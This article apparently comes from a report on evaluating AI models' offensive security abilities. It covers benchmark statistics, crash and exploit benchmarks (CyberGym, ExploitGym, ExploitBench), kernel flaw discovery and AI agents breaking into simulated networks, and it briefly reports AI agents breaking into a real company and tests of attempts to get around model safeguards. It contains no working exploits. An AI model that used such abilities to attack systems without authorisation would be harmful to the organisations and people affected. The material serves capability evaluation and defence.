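A score can change for two different reasons. The same model may do better or worse on the same tasks when the test runs again, and it may do better or worse on other tasks. Miller separates the two. Let $x$ be the model's probability of solving a particular task in one run. If a tester runs each of $n$ tasks $K$ times and averages the results, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

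$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. The second reflects luck within each task, and it is the only one that shrinks with more runs per task.

In one of Miller's examples, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first term is then 1/12, and the second is 1/6 for a single run. With 14 such tasks, the standard error is 13 percentage points for one run per task and 8.5 points for ten. Even a thousand runs per task would leave it at about 7.7 points, because more runs don't reduce the error that comes from having only 14 tasks.

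The Nginx test gives no estimate of the second term. The software stops at the first success, so the three rounds don't show how often a model would succeed again. For o1-preview, the luck within each task may be small, since a model that solves nearly everything within 15 attempts probably has a high chance of success on most tasks. Running the whole test five times would settle this and would cost about $530 at the original run's price.

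Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make the runs agree. In the example above, if the questions are true-or-false and the model always gives its more likely answer, each probability becomes 0 or 1. The variance within tasks disappears, but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

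### One project

All 14 vulnerabilities are in Nginx. A model might be unusually good at crashing Nginx, perhaps because its training data included so much about web servers, and do much worse on a video decoder. The test can't reveal this difference, however many times the tester reruns it.

Statisticians call tasks that share a source a cluster. Miller recommends a standard error that takes clusters into account. It adds up how far each cluster's results fall above or below the average score $\bar s$:

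$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster}} (s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this was three times as large as the ordinary standard error, so the ordinary one greatly exaggerated the test's precision.

The formula doesn't work for Nginx, which has only one cluster. The differences from the average cancel out exactly, so the standard error comes out as zero. This zero is meaningless because the formula estimates variation between clusters, which can't be estimated from a single cluster.

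In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this situation using the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 projects. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single project, the ordinary 95% intervals contained a system's score on the full test 83% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole projects never contained it, because there was only one project to resample.

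Information from outside the test can fill the gap. The quantity needed is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which measures how much more alike the results on two tasks from one source are than results on tasks from different sources. It is 0 if sharing a source makes no difference and 1 if all the tasks from a source have the same result. With $V$ tasks from each source, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by

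$$1 + (V-1)\rho.$$

Qiu's typical estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 0.037. If the same value held for Nginx, the factor would be 1 + 13 × 0.037, or about 1.5. The 14 vulnerabilities would then carry as much information as nine or ten from separate projects, and o1-preview's interval would widen modestly, to roughly 62% to 99%.

Qiu estimates a value of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a maths test with many variants of each question. At that value, the 14 vulnerabilities would provide little more information than one independent task.

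Nobody has published an estimate for planted flaws in C programs. Such flaws are surely less alike than variants of one maths question, but the value may well be higher than for SWE-bench, because the same organisers wrote all 14 flaws and 11 of them share a harness. Wheeler also reported that the AIxCC semifinal entries found many of the flaws in Nginx but only a few in most of the other projects, which suggests that the project makes a large difference.

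The remedy is to add projects before adding tasks. If $\rho$ were 0.74, two vulnerabilities from each of seven projects would give as much information as eight independent tasks, while fourteen from Nginx alone would give barely more than one task's worth. If $\rho$ is close to zero, the only disadvantage of using seven projects is the extra work of setting them up.

### What a score of zero rules out

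A model that triggers none of the 14 vulnerabilities may still be able to trigger others. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of failing all 14 is $(1-p)^{14}$. That falls to 5% when $p$ is 19%, so a tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence but can't rule out lower ones. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 22%.

A model that can trigger 19% of such vulnerabilities is far from harmless. Given a hundred of them, we would expect it to trigger 19, and a sanitizer would identify the successes automatically. Ruling out a rate above 5% would require 59 failures and no successes, and ruling out a rate above 1% would require 299 failures and no successes.

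A perfect score has the same weakness in reverse. After 14 successes in 14 tasks, a true rate of 81% is still plausible.

Even these limits apply only under the test's conditions. A model with no successes after 15 attempts in a simple scaffold might still succeed with better tools or a hundred attempts.

### How many tasks would be enough?

Suppose one model's true success rate is 70% and another's is 80%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the models attempt separate sets of tasks, or if only their totals are available, each model needs about

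$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2\,]}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference is squared, so smaller gaps quickly become expensive. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 tasks per model.

Testing both models on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because the models tend to fail the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 150 shared tasks are enough to tell 70% from 80%. For a similar paired comparison with a three-point gap, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed, and on that basis suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. CyberGym meets this standard, but nearly every other security test falls far short.

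A small gap between scores on *BountyBench* means little because the benchmark has only 40 flaws. Two versions of OpenAI's Codex agent each repaired 90% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5%, a difference of one flaw (36 versus 35). The 95% Wilson interval for the 90% score runs from 77% to 96%.

A test with only 14 vulnerabilities can easily miss even a large gap between models. Suppose the true gap between o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the one the test found, 3 vulnerabilities in 14, and that Claude never solves one that o1-preview fails. On 14 new vulnerabilities, the paired test would have only a 6% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so a tester who found no significant difference would have learned almost nothing. Under the same assumptions, 36 vulnerabilities would raise the chance to 81%.

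### The case for small tests

Good test tasks are expensive to create. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. They expect small, specialised tests to become more common, because the large ones mostly contain simpler questions that many models now answer correctly. It takes similarly skilled work to plant a realistic flaw in a web server, write its repair and confirm that an input triggers the flaw.

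A small test is also easier to get right. One person can read all 14 flaws and all 13 of o1-preview's successful inputs in a reasonable time. Nobody did this for CyberGym's 1,507 tasks before its release, and Ding and Wu later found inconsistencies in more than a fifth of them.

Adding tasks doesn't correct scoring errors like these. For a model that solves about 80% of CyberGym, the chance error is only about two points either way, but in the run that Ding and Wu examined, CyberGym's rule overstated the model's success by about five points. On the Nginx test, by contrast, a single wrong verdict moves the score by seven points, but a reviewer can check every verdict, so the remaining error is mostly due to chance.

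Some differences are large enough to show up with only 14 vulnerabilities. o1-preview scored 12 and o1-mini scored 0, although OpenAI released them on the same day, and the difference remains significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In an afternoon, a test of this size can show whether a model can do this kind of task at all, or whether a new model is far ahead of an old one. Ranking models that score 10 and 13 requires a larger test, preferably one that covers several projects.

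## What does a crash say about real attacks?

A perfect score on a thousand crash tasks would show only that a model can make programs misuse their memory. Stealing data or taking over a computer usually takes several more steps.

### From a flaw to harm

Suppose the greeting program runs on a company's server and still lacks its length check. An attacker first has to find the flaw, then write an input that gets past every earlier check and reaches it. At this point the worst result is probably a crash, which can take a service offline but doesn't give the attacker control. To gain control, the attacker has to corrupt memory precisely enough that the program keeps running and does something it should never do, such as carrying out the attacker's own instructions. Modern computers have defences against this, such as moving a program's data to unpredictable addresses each time it starts. Even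 full control of the greeting program may not help the attacker much if the customer database is on another machine.

| Step | Sign of success | Tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The agent locates it without a description | CyberGym level 0, CyberGym-E2E |
| Reach it | A sanitizer report | HonestCyberEval, CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E |
| Gain control | The program does something it should never allow | ExploitGym, ExploitBench |
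| Get past defences | The same, with standard protections on | ExploitBench, part of ExploitGym |
| Achieve a goal | For example, taking over a company network | Network tests such as Zero Energy |

A sanitizer stops a program at the first invalid memory access, so testers can't use one to check whether an attacker could go on to take control of the program. Wang and colleagues therefore had to recompile the programs without sanitizers when they built ExploitGym.

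A crash also doesn't reliably show how dangerous a flaw is. Most null pointer errors cause a crash and nothing worse. But in one ExploitGym task, the known input crashed only a debugging build of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, while the ordinary build reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still turned that input into a working exploit, which is an input or program that uses a flaw to gain control. The exploit stopped working when the researchers switched the usual defences back on.

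### Current scores for triggering faults

CyberGym scores have risen so much since GPT-5's 22% in 2025 that they have little room left to rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives Claude Opus 4.6's score as 74% in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review describes the test as essentially saturated by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The highest score in NVIDIA's list is 95.6%.

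CyberGym therefore no longer separates the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest achievable score and suspects that the real ceiling is lower. It also cites a result from Anthropic that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. A leading model's score thus depends mostly on whether it hits the particular flaw the testers had in mind, and the test's records are often unclear about which flaw that is. A five-point gap between two leading models is no larger than the scoring error that Ding and Wu found in a single run.

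The test can still distinguish a leading model from a much weaker one, such as OpenAegis with its 58.1%.

Removing the description makes the task even harder. CyberGym-E2E removes it for 920 historical vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and the agent's repair must also pass the project's own tests. In the main comparison, each agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task. GPT-5.4 triggered a sanitizer report in 67.9% of the tasks and repaired 97% of the flaws it triggered.

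When Shi and colleagues supplied the known triggering input and its crash report, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of the flaws. The lower rate suggests that agents tend to find flaws that are easier to repair. Even so, an agent that already has the crash can usually write a repair that passes the tests, so the harder part is finding and triggering the flaw. That part depends more on the budget than repair does. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered a flaw in 39.7% of tasks under the $10 limit and in 66.3% without it.

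### ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests the step after CyberGym, which ends once the agent triggers a flaw. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives the agent the source code, a description of a historical flaw and an input that already triggers it. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs the agent's own code on a target machine, with powers the program should never grant. To prove success, the agent retrieves a secret string that the testing software generates for the task and stores where the agent has no legitimate access.

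The tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs (mostly from CyberGym's collection), 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the main experiments, each agent had two hours per task, and the standard defences were off.

Agents often obtained the secret through a different flaw from the one in the task, so Wang and colleagues had language models read the record of each success and decide whether the agent had used the intended flaw. They then reran all the confirmed successes with standard defences on.

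| Model | Secret retrieved | Through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The gap between the two leading models depends on the counting rule. Mythos Preview is 37 tasks ahead if only the intended flaw counts, but 16 ahead if any flaw does. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the totals that count any flaw are the better guide to danger. The totals that count only the intended flaw are more useful to a developer who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is. GPT-5.5 led on the intended kernel flaws, exploiting 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

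The comparison has some weaknesses. According to the ExploitGym paper, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, with an extra file of instructions that the other models did not have, but Anthropic says that all models had identical prompts. A Claude model was also the only judge of Mythos Preview's runs, while two models from different companies judged most of the others. In a check against 58 human verdicts, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. The check included 28 such exploits, so at that rate the judge would have wrongly credited about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes, too few to change the order of the models.

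Across all seven models, agents repeated 69 of their 369 confirmed successes with the defences on. This result probably exaggerates how much the defences help, because the researchers reran only tasks an agent had already solved. Agents do not always solve the same task twice, so some of the reruns would presumably have failed with the defences off too. Rerunning the solved tasks both with and without the defences would separate the defences' effect from this variation between runs.

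The two-hour limit also kept scores down. With six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits throughout, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Together, all the runs solved 239 tasks. An agent can't solve every task, because some of the flaws don't let an attacker gain control. Epoch AI reports that the test's makers estimate 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this with defences off.

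GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per confirmed exploit once the failures are included. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaws, which the test supplied.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is much smaller. It uses 41 historical flaws, all in V8, and gives the model the flawed version and the official fix. Its main advantage is measuring partial progress. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain that it divides an exploit into 16 capabilities grouped in five tiers. The lowest tiers involve reaching and triggering the flaw, and the highest requires running any chosen instructions in the whole V8 process.

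Software checks every capability, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For the higher tiers, it reruns each exploit with a different memory layout each time, which catches exploits that worked for only one layout.

All the models could reach or trigger the flaws. Only those released since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards control inside V8's sandbox, a defence that confines a fault to one region of memory. Mythos Preview was the only model that could then reliably escape the sandbox. It reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting successes across two versions of the test with three trials each. No other model reached that tier on any flaw with the same scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a private scaffold.

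With 41 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for Mythos Preview's result is 36% to 66%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between it and the models that scored zero, though all 41 flaws are in one piece of software.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the technology blog noze. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. Memory could explain part of the drop, since people have had years to write about the older flaws. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, because the original set contained only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker take control, and the new set may include some that don't.

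GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% on ExploitGym counts unsolvable tasks as failures. If 60% to 70% of the flaws allow control, the model solved roughly two-thirds of the tasks that anyone could solve.

### Do crash scores predict exploit scores?

Three models appear in the published results of both CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym. For Claude Opus 4.6, the table uses the result without the $10 limit, because the model spent about $22 per task on average on ExploitGym.

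| Model | Triggered a fault (CyberGym-E2E) | Confirmed exploits (ExploitGym) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 54 of 898 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.3% | 15 of 898 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 12 of 898 (1.3%) |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at triggering faults, but GPT-5.4 produced more than three times as many exploits. Opus 4.6 was far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at triggering faults but only slightly better at exploiting them.

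Crash and exploit results differed even more in how they changed over time. A model that already scored 74% on CyberGym could improve by at most 26 points. On ExploitGym's ordinary programs, most of them from the same collection, Opus 4.6 exploited 12 of the 520 intended flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 107, about nine times as many. Someone following only the crash scores would have seen a test approaching its ceiling and missed this increase in the more dangerous skill.

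Writing an exploit requires abilities that crash tests do not. To trigger an overflow, a model needs to know that the input is too long for the buffer, but to use the overflow, it also has to work out what lies next to the buffer while the program runs and carry out a long plan. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs averaged 257 model calls.

Successful exploitation also depends on whether a model keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 of the intended flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often labeled a flaw impossible to exploit early on and stopped.

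The choice of flaws also weakens the link between the two kinds of score. In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, agents exploited a larger share of the flaws reported by people than of those found by a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fuzzer-found flaws being less severe on average. A fuzzer found every flaw in CyberGym, so it may contain relatively few of the flaws that attackers would most want.

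A low crash score is more informative about real attacks than a high one. A model that can't trigger flaws will rarely manage an attack that depends on a memory error unless someone else supplies the triggering input. A high score doesn't show whether the model can also control what the program does after the flaw is triggered.

### Unknown flaws in current software

All these tests use known flaws, but CyberGym also included an open search of current software. In that search, GPT-5's 56 crashes led to 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1's 16 crashes led to 7. GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym itself. In the AIxCC final, competing systems found another 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

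*A thousand fewer paths to root*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's automated system searches the Linux kernel for flaws, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could use them and writes repairs. Some of its agents look for possible flaws and others analyse them. In one run, the system confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer gain full control of it, and it generated a repair for each.

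The system found 1,724 flaws in total, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes a report by Axios. It built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). Even this highly capable system built none for the other 776, though some of those may be impossible to exploit. The exploits included at least ten techniques that nobody had described before.

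Training contamination can't explain the discovery of a flaw that nobody had reported. But a third of the Linux flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If that means a third of the 948, about 630 were new to the public. What other people had written might have helped the model find the rest, whether it saw that writing in its training data or during the search.

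These counts don't give a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. The system found nearly all of the Linux kernel's flaws of this kind if there were 1,000, but fewer than one in twenty if there were 20,000.

The cost per discovery is easier to measure. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, which Kovacs (2026) calculates in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* as roughly $1,280 for each exploited flaw. The figure applies only to this system and this version of Linux, and it would probably rise as developers fixed the flaws that were cheapest to find.

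Results also vary widely between projects. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data. Four others it reported turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws, so there may have been few left to find.

### Taking over a network

Even a working exploit affects only one program or machine. In a real break-in, the attacker isn't given the faulty file or a triggering input, and has no sanitizer to confirm each success. The attacker also has to choose among many machines, and an insecure setting on one of them may be more useful than any memory error.

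Network tests, often called cyber ranges, imitate this situation. The hardest range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an earlier range, The Last Ones, represented a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for a model to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

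GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

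AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news analysis of the test, adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in its setup gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut off its access. AISI had said after an earlier range test that it planned to test models against active monitoring and live responses.

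Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, but that range applies only to repeated runs on Zero Energy. More runs can't show how the model would do on other software. The same limit applies to the 14 flaws in Nginx.

That result came from simulated networks, but OpenAI agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July. Other tests also show newer models doing better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that average success on a set of full attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of tasks involving real software and hardware, success on those rated hard rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved a task in the top difficulty class.

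The network results also show why a test on C code can underestimate the danger. A model that scores low on crashes and exploits might still take over a company's network through weak passwords and bad settings, without causing a memory error.

### How much have these abilities been overstated?

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

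For exploits, it combined about fifteen security tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Scores on several popular tests, including CyberGym, were also near the maximum, so those tests could not show a gap between the two models.

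The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had promised them up to $100 million in credits to use it, and a large increase in spending on older models might have uncovered many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Recognising flaws is easier than finding them, so this result only partly undermines Anthropic's claim. To settle the matter, someone would have to run an older model and Mythos Preview on the same software with the same budget.

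Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it makes fewer false reports and better judges which flaws are serious. Both follow from its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

The laboratories put more weight on what follows a crash, which is developing an exploit. Cheng and colleagues call Mythos Preview's exploit development a step change and expect models of its level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026, which would sharply reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but much of the evidence comes from outside the company. ExploitBench's two makers checked the transcripts that Anthropic sent them. Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that one of them, Lee, had once discussed with another expert and that both experts had dismissed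 as too complex.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose cyber abilities it rated "Critical" at launch. AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported this rating. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. A crash test alone could not justify the rating, since neither condition is about crashes.

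By December 2026, the sceptics' case about exploits looks weak. No one has directly answered Epoch AI's question about finding flaws, but it matters less once a system can find and exploit hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel for about the price of a house in an expensive city. Safeguards on public models now account for much of the gap between what the strongest models can do and what an ordinary user can do with them. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

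### Defensive uses

Defenders need the same skills. A developer with a list of 500 crashes must decide which to repair first, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is urgent. An input that triggers the crash also lets the developer check a repair. A failed attempt at an exploit is weaker evidence that a flaw is not urgent, since a better attacker might succeed where the model failed.

Models can also improve the older tools. In an example from OpenAI, engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing laboratory with dozens of harnesses and several builds of the software. The model chose where to search next using reports of which code the inputs had reached. The work took less than a day, and the engineers estimated it would normally take them at least several weeks.

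Automatic repairs still need human review. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the repairs in CyberGym-E2E passed every automatic check but left the underlying mistake in the code. These repairs only added a check where the sanitizer had reported the fault, so someone who found another way to reach the mistake could still exploit it.

Like CyberGym's level 3, ExploitBench puts the model in the position of an attacker who studies a newly published patch. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, organisations that take weeks to install it are exposed for most of that time. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos Preview would force organisations to install patches much faster.
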